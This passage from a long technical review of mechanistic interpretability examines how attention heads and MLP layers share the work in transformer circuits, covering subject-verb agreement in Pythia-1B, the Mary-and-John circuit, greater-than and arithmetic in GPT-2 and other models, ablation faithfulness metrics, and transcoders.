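2. Head 7 in layer 13, or L13H7, copies this information to "cabinet". (Gemma's head has the same label by coincidence.)
3. At "cabinet", eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to the copied information and change the scores of the verb forms. Three of them promote the correct form and five oppose it.

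The ten neurons at the subject respond to singular nouns much as they do to words with no grammatical number. So the model seems to use the singular as a default and to signal only the plural. This fits its behaviour very early in training, when it preferred singular verbs after every subject.

Pythia's MLP layers have no gates, so the model can't use one neuron for both verb forms as Gemma does. Instead, one neuron in layer 14 fires after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", and another fires after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has".

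It is unclear why the model has neurons that oppose the correct form. Replacing the activations of all five with their averages strengthens the model's preference for the right verb by 25 per cent. Perhaps these neurons keep the model from being overconfident, as the final layer may in the models Lv and colleagues studied.

Yao and colleagues measured the circuit with the agreement gap, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb form. If $G$ is the normal gap, they define

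$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}.$$

$G_{\text{mean}}$ is the gap after replacing the circuit's activations with averages. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after replacing them with activations from the same sentence with the other grammatical number, such as "The key to the cabinet". $G_{\text{other}}$ is the unmodified model's gap on that other sentence, where a negative value means that the model scores the other verb form higher.

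On the test sentences, $G$ is 3.48, so the model favours the right form by about 32 to 1, and $G_{\text{other}}$ is −3.48. With the circuit's activations averaged, the gap falls to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 2.72/3.48, or 78 per cent. With swapped activations, it falls to −2.29, and the sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent. The table compares the circuit with its parts and with its "scope", which consists of L13H7 and every neuron in the layers and positions where Yao and colleagues looked for the circuit:

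| Components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (114,688 neurons and L13H7) | 83% | 88% |
| Circuit (18 neurons and L13H7) | 78% | 83% |
| L13H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| One direction in L13H7's output | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions of L13H7's output | −5% | −3% |

Yao and colleagues trained the single direction to have as large an effect as possible, so its high scores are not surprising. The last row is a better test, and it shows that agreement barely changes when they alter everything in the head's output except this direction. The head therefore seems to carry grammatical number along one dimension, like the head in Gemma.

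The 68 per cent score for L13H7 includes the contributions of MLP layers before and after it, so it doesn't mean that attention accounts for two thirds of the computation. Scores of this kind can add up to more than 100 per cent. If a signal's only route is through a neuron, then a head, then another neuron, removing any one of the three destroys the whole signal, so each scores 100 per cent and the total is 300 per cent.

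"Sufficiency" is also a weaker condition here than it sounds. Yao and colleagues left the rest of the model running normally, so the 83 per cent shows that the circuit can control the choice of verb, but not that it could produce the choice alone. They then ran the reverse test, keeping the circuit as it was and replacing the activations of all the other neurons in the scope with those from sentences with the opposite grammatical number. The gap barely changed, at 3.54. This is strong evidence that few neurons outside the circuit matter for agreement at these two positions.

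### What this circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP layer from the scope because removing it does too much damage. Replacing its output at the subject with an average raised the model's loss on the correct verb by 0.82, which cuts the verb's typical probability by more than half. Doing the same in layer 5 lowered the loss by only 0.01.

They suggest that the first MLP layer may construct the number information that the circuit then transports. This is plausible, but the loss on "are" would also rise if removing the layer lowered the probability of verbs in general or erased information about which noun came before. A better test would be whether the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is" without that layer. The circuit starts from a noun already represented as plural, so it doesn't explain how the model forms that representation. The missing step probably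 doesn't involve copying information from other positions, since the only word before the subject in these sentences is "The".

The circuit also omits some of the routes that carry grammatical number. A second head, L15H2, carries a weaker version of the same signal. L13H7 also reads from the preposition, with about half the effect of its connection to the subject, so other heads must have copied the number to the preposition first. The scope excludes these routes too, so the circuit looks more complete compared with the scope than it would compared with the whole model.

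Yao and colleagues chose the final list of neurons partly by hand. They scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the agreement gap. They combined high-scoring neurons with a few they had picked by hand using another method, then removed three of the 21 candidates because they made little difference. They don't claim that the result is the best or smallest possible circuit, or the model's complete mechanism for agreement.

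There is fairly good evidence that the circuit works beyond the sentences used to find it, although having so many choices created a risk that it would not. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73 per cent and its sufficiency 82 per cent. It also worked with new nouns, new verbs and relative clauses ("The guard that liked the doctor"). But when Yao and colleagues added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42 per cent. They suspect that the eight neurons at the end work only when the last word belongs to a noun phrase. If so, the model needs additional neurons to choose the verb in other contexts, even though the grammatical rule is the same.

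### The carrying head changes during training

Pythia-1B learned agreement early but kept reorganising the circuit. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, it already answered 99 per cent of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than at the end. The table shows how its components changed after that. The first column of results gives the number of neurons at the subject that Yao and colleagues needed to reach 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. The other columns give the lower of the two scores for each head:

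| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

At step 5,000, L15H7 looked like the agreement head, but by the end of training it hardly matters. The neurons were more stable. Of the 21 that sufficed at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set of 31. These neurons provided input to L15H7 at first and gradually shifted to L13H7.

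Yao and colleagues saw similar changes in ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points. In six of the ten, the most important head at step 2,000 was no longer the most important at the end of training. So a model needs some head to carry grammatical number, but which head does so seems to depend partly on chance.

Even within one trained model, it is uncertain exactly which components belong to an agreement circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 study of five models, extracted 75 agreement circuits using different samples of nouns. The circuits retained, on average, about 90 per cent or more of each model's accuracy. Circuits for rare and common nouns contained different connections, but they differed no more than circuits from two samples of equally common nouns. Finding different components in two circuits is therefore weak evidence that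 the mechanisms differ.

### Other kinds of grammar

Agreement is a small part of grammar, and other parts may rely on different components. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and proceeded as follows:

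1. Run the model on half of the pairs and record the activations at the last token of each sentence.
2. Select the 1 per cent of units whose activations differ most reliably in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.
3. Set these units to zero and test whether the model still gives the grammatical sentence in the other pairs a higher probability.

Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models, with 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral and only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points.

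The gap between selected and random units also depends on the type of ablation. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the activations with an average value instead of zero, the drops were 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones, so the gap shrank from 6 points to 2. They used one average for all units, though each unit's own average would have been a better replacement. This overall average is close to zero in most of the models, so using it there is nearly the same as setting the activations to zero.

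The main experiment doesn't distinguish between attention and MLP layers. Its "units" are single coordinates of the residual stream after each block, to which both kinds of component have added their outputs. But in an appendix, Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and MLP layers separately. For agreement, they found mainly MLP units. They found mainly attention units for three other phenomena:

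- Binding, which determines what words like "himself" can refer to.
- Filler-gap dependencies, as in "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of "buy".
- Negative polarity items, such as "ever", which is fine in "No customer has ever complained" but not in "The customer has ever complained".

If this is right, the slogan is wrong about agreement and closer to right about the other three. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that MLP layers mainly handle local dependencies and attention mainly handles long-distance ones. But even to notice the mistake in "these book", a model needs attention to bring information about "these" to the position of "book", so at most the MLP layers do more of the processing after that step.

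The comparison itself may also be unreliable. Kryvosheieva and colleagues located the attention and MLP units but didn't ablate them separately, so we don't know whether the model needs the units they found. They also looked only at the last token of each sentence, where the model may be reacting to an error several words back. A head that carried the subject's number to the verb would have done so at an earlier token and wouldn't appear in the count.

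Counting units can be a misleading way to judge their importance, even when all the components are known. The circuit for Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and only one attention head, but agreement mostly breaks down without the head. The appendix therefore gives a reason to look for MLP layers in explanations of agreement, but it doesn't show that attention is less important.

### Does meaning have circuits of its own?

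According to the second half of the slogan, meaning should rely on MLP layers in a way that grammar doesn't. Hanna and colleagues made the closest large comparison, although they divided language differently. They compared formal tasks, which test whether a model gets the form of language right, with functional tasks, which require it to reason, use facts or follow a situation. This distinction comes from research on the human brain and counts the meanings of words as part of form.

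| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |
| "Maria said that" → "she" | The Mary and John task |
| "The customer that the managers liked has" → "never", not "ever" | Recalling which object is in which box |
| "One trult, two" → "trults" | Recalling the colour of an object on a table |
| "Roses are a type of" → "flower" | Continuing a year: "from 1842 to 18" → "43" or later |

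For each task, Hanna and colleagues searched each of five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between components, with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. The circuits contained 0.7 per cent of all connections for subject-verb agreement and 3 per cent for the colours task.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11, which is the typical value for a formal task paired with a functional one. Two formal tasks had a typical overlap of 0.15, only slightly higher. By this measure, there is no sign of one circuit for form and another for function.

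The components that the circuits shared were mostly MLP layers. Every circuit, including the one for subject-verb agreement, contained every MLP layer, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP layer to another. If MLP layers mainly handled meaning, one would expect a faithful circuit for agreement to work without most of them.

However, the method makes it easy for an MLP layer to count as part of a circuit. Hanna and colleagues treat each layer as one component, like a single head, although it contains thousands of neurons. They include the layer if any of its connections is in the circuit. Two tasks could use the same layer for completely different purposes, and this seems to be common. When they split the components' outputs into single coordinates, the circuits for different tasks had little in common.

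Researchers also tested whether a circuit found for one task can perform another. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, a formal circuit typically scored 0.11 on other formal tasks, and a functional circuit scored 0.14 on other functional tasks. When circuits were tested on tasks of the other type, typical scores were 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. All these scores are low, but the pattern was consistent enough for an automatic grouping to separate the formal tasks from the functional ones.

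Completing "Roses are a type of" is the task most relevant to the slogan because it depends on the meaning of a word. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits can perform them, this one fell into the same group as agreement and the other grammatical tasks. When they grouped the tasks by shared connections, it joined the Mary and John task and the ones about boxes and colours, which involve following a situation. If MLP layers handled meaning, one might expect word meaning and factual knowledge to form a group of their own, but neither method produced one.

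A control experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues makes grammar even harder to separate from word meaning. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with unrelated words of similar length and frequency, so that the meaning changed but the grammar stayed correct. Then they searched for units that respond to the change. On average, 13 per cent of the agreement units were also among these units. Different types of agreement shared more units with each other, 15 to 23 per cent, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax.

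Agreement shared only 6 to 8 per cent of its units with other kinds of grammar. By the study's measure, it has more in common with changes in word meaning than with the rest of syntax. The comparison isn't exact, because the altered sentences were made from the same materials, including the agreement sentences. Still, it suggests that "syntax" may be too broad a category to assign to one kind of component.

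Semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, would be a good test of the slogan because they can differ from grammatical roles. The agent, the one who acts, is the first noun in "The dog chased the cat" and the second in "The dog was chased by the cat". To identify the agent, a model has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb.

In principle, either an MLP neuron or an attention head could do this. Attention could copy the relevant information to one position, where a neuron would respond to the combination, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. Alternatively, a head's query could encode that the verb is passive, so that the head attends to the noun after "by". Attention would then compute something about meaning without a neuron.

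Researchers have begun to study semantic roles inside language models. Yao and colleagues cite work by Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) that traces circuits for semantic roles through training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) combines ablations with linear classifiers, which are used to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" from the vectors of a model that was not trained on the task. A classifier can succeed whether an attention head or an MLP layer supplied the information. To determine which did, researchers would have to ablate heads and MLP layers separately and check that the model keeps its other abilities.

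## What does a circuit made only of attention heads leave unexplained?

A circuit made only of attention heads can explain how information moves through a text. It doesn't explain how MLP layers prepare that information before the heads move it, or what they compute from it afterwards. How much is missing depends on the behaviour. In the sentences about Mary and John, the information the heads move is the answer itself. When GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the heads move "32", which would be a wrong answer, and MLP layers use it to make later years more likely.

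### How the heads find "Mary"

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" follows a simple rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Its 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repetition |
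| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", read this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
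| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") could steer the name movers away from the word "John" or from the position where "John" first occurs. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with other names or with the two names in swapped positions. The logit difference was roughly $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 if the heads carry the normal position and −1 if they carry the swapped one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the normal, an unrelated or the swapped name. With only the position swapped, the formula gives −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model prefers "John". The heads therefore mostly pass on which position to avoid. How the model encodes that position is still unclear.

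### What the 87 per cent measures

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness as 87 per cent while all 12 MLP layers kept running. They kept the outputs of the 26 heads only at the positions where the circuit uses them, or 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position, and replaced all other head outputs with averages.

This result is substantial because it shows that the model needs little information about the names from the other 98.9 per cent. But the score would have been the same however much the MLP layers processed the names.

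An appendix to the paper reports that, with all the heads in place, removing any one MLP layer after the first made little difference. Removing all eleven of these layers together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which means odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "John". That is −31 per cent on the scale where the circuit scores 87 per cent. One possible reason it is negative is that heads without the signal to avoid "John" copy both names, and "John" occurs twice. However, removing eleven layers at once also gives the heads very unusual inputs, so the result shows that the model needs these layers but not what they do.

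The score has two other weaknesses, both unrelated to MLP layers. It compares averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel. If the full model has logit differences of 3 and 4 on two sentences and the circuit has 6 and 1, both average 3.5 and the circuit gets a perfect score. The score can also be higher for a worse explanation. Wang and colleagues tested a circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 97 per cent. Anyone choosing by this score alone would prefer the smaller circuit and overlook the heads that make the right answer less likely.

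Finally, the logit difference compares only two names. The full model ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the same model and task, probably because it requires the right name to rank above every other token.

### The first MLP layer prepares what heads read

The first MLP layer matters much more in this task than any other MLP layer. Removing it alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. It runs after only one attention layer, so its output probably depends mostly on the current token. One can think of it as an extended embedding, a second table that gives each token a richer vector. Of the circuit's 26 heads, 24 come later in the model and read a residual stream that already contains this vector. Removing the layer could therefore have this effect even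 if it does nothing specific to Mary and John.

Even the evidence that name movers copy names relies on the first MLP layer. Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after that layer and multiplied it by a name mover's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the five top-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. So name movers can copy a name from its vector after the first MLP layer, but this test didn't check whether they could copy it from the plain embedding.

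Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, give a more precise idea of what the layer contributes. They searched trained models for a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone. They kept the embeddings fixed and trained a mask that sets other weights to zero, optimizing it to match bigram probabilities while removing as many weights as possible.

Chang and Bergen found that about 10 million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions in every model they tested, up to a billion parameters. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings produced surprisals (the negative log probability of the actual next token) that had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a bigram table. The full model's correlation was 0.63. The first MLP layer held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer. When Chang and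 Bergen removed the subnetwork from the full model, the model's predictions became drastically worse.

In a model without MLP layers, the direct path from embedding to unembedding supplies the bigram statistics. In the models discussed here, the first MLP layer seems to supply much of this information. Bigram statistics favour words such as "the" after "to", so the probability of "Mary" depends on the strength of the heads' output relative to this bigram prediction, which a head-only circuit does not describe.

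However, the subnetwork's location is not entirely learned, because the same search also finds subnetworks concentrated in the first MLP layer of models with random weights, although these match the bigram table less well. Chang and Bergen suggest that the architecture, combined with training on next-token prediction, may favour this layer.

### An arrow between two heads can hide an MLP layer

In a diagram of the Mary and John circuit, an arrow runs from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. If we number the layers from 0 to 11, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. At least one MLP layer therefore runs between them at the same token position, and it can read the S-inhibition heads' output and change the name movers' input.

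Since Wang and colleagues count a path through MLP layers as direct, the arrow can't show whether an MLP layer contributes to the effect. Suppose that patching an S-inhibition head changes the logit difference by 2. The head might produce 0.5 of that change by acting on the name movers directly through the residual stream, and 1.5 by acting on them through a neuron in MLP layer 8. The experiment would give a value of 2 and the diagram would show one arrow, just as if the neuron played no part.

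The difference matters for predicting what the model does with other sentences. A direct connection passes on the same signal whenever the first head writes it, apart from rescaling. A neuron might pass it on only if the sentence also contains a verb of giving. The arrow would then be right for "John gave a drink to" but wrong for a sentence with the same pattern of names and a different verb. In the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, some neurons do amplify the plural signal before a head copies it.

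### When heads deliver the wrong answer

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examines prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number from 33 to 99 is a sensible continuation. The paper scores GPT-2 small on each prompt by subtracting the total probability of the years up to and including the start year from that of the later years. The average score was 81.7 per cent.

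Unlike the study of Mary and John, this one searched both kinds of component from the start. To see which ones matter, the researchers gave selected paths in the model the same sentence with the start year changed to 1701. A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01 and make the prediction worse. The search led to a circuit of seven heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLP layers:

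1. At the final "17", the heads attend to "32" in the start year and copy it into the residual stream. The token whose score their output raises most is "32" itself.
2. MLP layer 8 reads this and mainly affects the later MLP layers. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14 per cent, and patching its paths through later MLP layers lowered it by 39 per cent.
3. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after 32. MLP layer 11 raises roughly the next 50 years, which stops the war from lasting too long.

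When everything outside the circuit received the 1701 sentence, the score was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the original. When only the circuit received it, the score fell to −36.6 per cent.

A search for heads alone, with the MLP layers left running during the test, would probably have found much the same heads, and the test could have produced a high score. But a circuit that copies "32" can't explain why the model doesn't output "32".

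No single neuron can do the comparison either. A neuron always changes the scores of the end years in the same proportions, and its activation sets only the size and direction of the change. But the right pattern depends on the start year. Several neurons can approximate it together. One neuron might fire for start years after 30 and lower the scores of all end years up to 30, while another does the same with a threshold of 60. For a start year of 45, only the first fires, so the scores of 31 to 45 wrongly stay the same. Neurons with thresholds in between would narrow this gap. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 together roughly produce the right pattern, and that adding more neurons sharpens it.

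Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same components and again favours later years, this time wrongly. The MLP layers therefore seem to respond to the year they receive from the heads, whether or not the sentence calls for a later one. They could be using a lookup table with an entry for each year or doing something closer to a real comparison, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

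### Arithmetic

In arithmetic, too, attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last token, and MLP layers compute the result. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave GPT-J questions like "How much is 25 plus 7?" and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on a question with different numbers. At the last token, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from MLP layers around layer 20.

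A layer could have a large effect because it carries the numbers in the question or because it carries the result. To tell which, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a layer carries only the result, swapping its output between these questions should change nothing, because both outputs represent 32. If it carries the numbers, the swap should still have an effect, because later layers might then receive a mixture such as 25 and 18.

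The effect of MLP layers 19 and 20 fell sharply on these pairs, while the effect of the attention layers stayed about the same. This is good evidence that attention brings the numbers to the end of the question and that the result first appears in the MLP layers. The same pattern appeared in three other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The next step is to explain how neurons get from 25 and 7 to 32. Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the neurons use a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers or promotes a simple class of results, such as those in a certain range or with a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 30 to 39 and another adds 1 to every number ending in 2. Then 32 scores 2, while 35 and 42 score 1, so the correct sum scores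 highest even though neither neuron computed 25 + 7.

Real neurons fit their labels less neatly. Nikankin and colleagues labelled one neuron in layer 30 as promoting results from 4 to 6 and the digit pattern 005. It gives its highest scores to "5", "005" and "05", but its top ten also includes 948, 891 and 349, which are outside the range 4 to 6.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether such neurons depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations in digits, in Python code and as word problems, and ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The 50 to 100 highest-ranked neurons per layer overlapped more across the three formats than larger or smaller selections did. The 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when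 they replaced all but 100 to 500 shared neurons in each later layer with averages.

The researchers call these neurons "sufficient", but only within the late MLP layers. All attention heads, and all MLP layers before layer 16, still ran normally. The test therefore has the same gap as the one for Mary and John, with the roles of attention heads and MLP layers reversed. It shows that the model needs few other late neurons, but not how the numbers reach them.

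In another experiment, they chose calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the activations of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. But the copied activations come from late layers, where the answer is already present, so they may simply insert the answer. That would correct the failed run even if the original error was an attention head fetching the wrong number. The shared neurons also don't always do quite the same job, since on average only 31 per cent of them received exactly the same labels in all three formats.

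### MLP layers react to an ablation

Removing a head changes what later MLP layers receive, and their response can hide the head's importance. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured how much each attention layer directly adds to the score of the model's top answer. Then they replaced each layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

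The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. A later attention layer often added more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

For example, suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the score of "Seattle" and a later MLP layer subtracts 2. After we ablate the attention layer, the MLP layer might subtract only 0.5, and another attention layer might add 0.6 more than before. The score then falls by only 3 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. A researcher who used this drop to measure the first attention layer's normal contribution would underestimate it by 70 per cent.

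MLP layers account for more of this reaction with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention in layer 23 of 32, almost all of the reaction came from MLP layers. This need not be a repair mechanism, because an MLP layer that always cancels a fraction of what the residual stream contains will cancel less when the stream contains less.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent. They looked for the cause among the heads and found the eight backup name movers, along with negative name movers that had become less negative. They guessed that the backups exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. But the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, also shows compensation. Since they searched only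 the heads, they couldn't have found out whether MLP layers also compensated.

### The score depends on how one ablates

Since a faithfulness test always leaves something running, the choice of what to leave affects the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that any such test involves:

- the size of the units, such as whole layers, heads or neurons
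- whether to replace a unit's output everywhere or only on certain connections
- what to replace it with
- whether to do so at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

A comparison of seven well-known studies, including those on Mary and John, on docstrings and on greater-than, found that no two had made the same six choices. The scores of existing circuits were highly sensitive to changes in these choices that seem unimportant.

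Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but their test either kept a head's whole output or replaced all of it. This can miss a connection. For example, a circuit diagram might show head A feeding head B, which raises the right answer's score by 2.5, but omit A's connection to an MLP layer, which raises the score by another 1.5. If we keep both heads and let the MLP layer run, we recover all 4 points, or 100 per cent. If we keep only the connections in the diagram, the MLP layer receives A's output from another sentence, and we recover 2.5 of the 4 points, or 63 per cent.

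Miller and colleagues see the ablation as part of the definition of the task that the circuit has to perform, and they don't claim that one of these methods is right. If we replace outputs with averages over sentences about other people, the circuit has to supply only the right name. If we set the outputs to zero, it also has to supply the information that a name comes next. This is a reasonable position, but it means that "87 per cent faithful" is incomplete without a description of what the ablation left in place.

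### Is a map of the routes enough?

A defender of head-only circuits can reply that they were meant only to explain how information moves between positions. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because the task requires this movement, and they list the effect of the MLP layers among the things they don't understand. The basic logic of the task also doesn't require MLP layers, since Adhikari trained an attention-only model with two heads that solves a symbolic version of it.

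The circuit also makes correct predictions. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the text, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but an explanation that passes it is clearly useful.

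So the reply is convincing for claims about routes. It is weaker for Wang and colleagues' claim that the circuit "completes the bulk of this task", because the MLP layers were running throughout. Even a claim about routes can depend on MLP layers, since a head's queries and keys are computed from vectors that these layers helped produce. If an MLP layer makes the name movers attend to "Mary", it is part of the reason the information takes that route.

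Whether heads are enough therefore depends on the exact claim, and each claim calls for a different check:

| Claim | Check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The heads deliver the answer itself | Multiply their output by the unembedding matrix and see whether the answer scores highest | Largely true for Mary and John, false for greater-than, where "32" scores highest |
| One head affects another directly | Patch the first head while holding all MLP outputs between them fixed | Unknown for Mary and John, because the test counted paths through MLP layers as direct |
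| The heads can do the task without sentence-specific help from MLP layers | Replace MLP outputs with averages too | Doubtful for Mary and John, where the logit difference fell to −1.1 even with all heads intact |
| An ablation measures a head's normal contribution | Compare the direct contributions of all later heads and MLP layers before and after | False for many attention layers in the Chinchilla model |

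In the third check, if the averages come from sentences with the same grammar, the MLP layers still supply everything those sentences have in common. Repeating the test with more varied sentences would show how much the heads depend on that shared information. Restoring the MLP layers one at a time, starting with the first, would also show how few of them the circuit needs.

Chang and Bergen propose a stricter test, which would add the circuit to a small subnetwork rather than remove parts from a full model. The subnetwork would do something simple and well understood, such as predicting bigrams. If the heads then produce "Mary", nothing unexplained elsewhere in the model can be responsible. The bigram subnetwork already contains much of what the first MLP layer supplies, so the heads wouldn't fail merely because they rely on that layer. If they still didn't produce "Mary", one could add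 MLP neurons until the behaviour appeared, and those neurons would belong in the explanation.

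## Do methods that look inside the MLP layers give complete explanations?

Methods that look inside MLP layers explain more than circuits made only of attention heads, but their explanations are still incomplete. Many replace the MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret but only approximates them. Using the model's own neurons avoids this approximation, but the resulting circuits are often still too large to interpret. Most methods also take each head's attention weights as given, so they trace what information a head moved without explaining why it attended where it did.

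### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

A transcoder is a second, much wider MLP layer. Researchers train it to produce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs, with only a few of its neurons active at a time. They call these neurons features. Dunefsky and colleagues, who trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, use the form

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

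A feature's encoder and decoder vectors correspond to a neuron's input and output vectors. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x).$$

The first term penalises errors, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$. A transcoder that reproduces an output exactly with ten features, each at an activation of 1, has a loss of 0 + 1 = 1. One that makes a squared error of 0.3 with two features, each at an activation of 2, has a loss of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the second transcoder, which has fewer active features but reproduces the output less accurately.

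A sparse autoencoder has a similar objective, but it reconstructs its own input. If researchers train one before an MLP layer and another after it, the MLP's neurons still lie between the two. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on which neurons are active, so a measurement on one text may not hold for another. For example, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, but it would not show whether English surnames do the same.

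With transcoders, researchers can read the connection from the weights. If an earlier feature has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and a later one has encoder vector $e_j$, the first directly adds

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of the second at the same position, leaving aside layer normalisation. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 always contributes 1.5. This recovers part of what path expansion offered in attention-only models. The later feature still has a threshold, so a path has to stop there, but it stops at a unit that researchers can hope to label.

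Dunefsky and colleagues tested how informative these connections are by explaining features without looking at any text that activates them. One feature in GPT-2 small got its input from features for semicolons at the current position and, through attention heads, from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fires on semicolons between citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a good test because the guess could easily have been wrong, but they studied only a few cases this way.

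They also returned to the task of continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They replaced MLP layer 10 with a transcoder, kept only the features whose activations varied most between start years, and compared this with keeping the most variable neurons of the original layer. The transcoder did better when they kept fewer than 24 units. Its most variable features fire for start years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow. This behavior is much easier to describe than a pattern over many neurons.

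However, the transcoder didn't recover the model's full performance. The comparison probably also favours the transcoder, because Dunefsky and colleagues set all the other units to zero. Most transcoder features are already zero, but later layers may rely on the neurons' average output.

### Tracing two steps of recall

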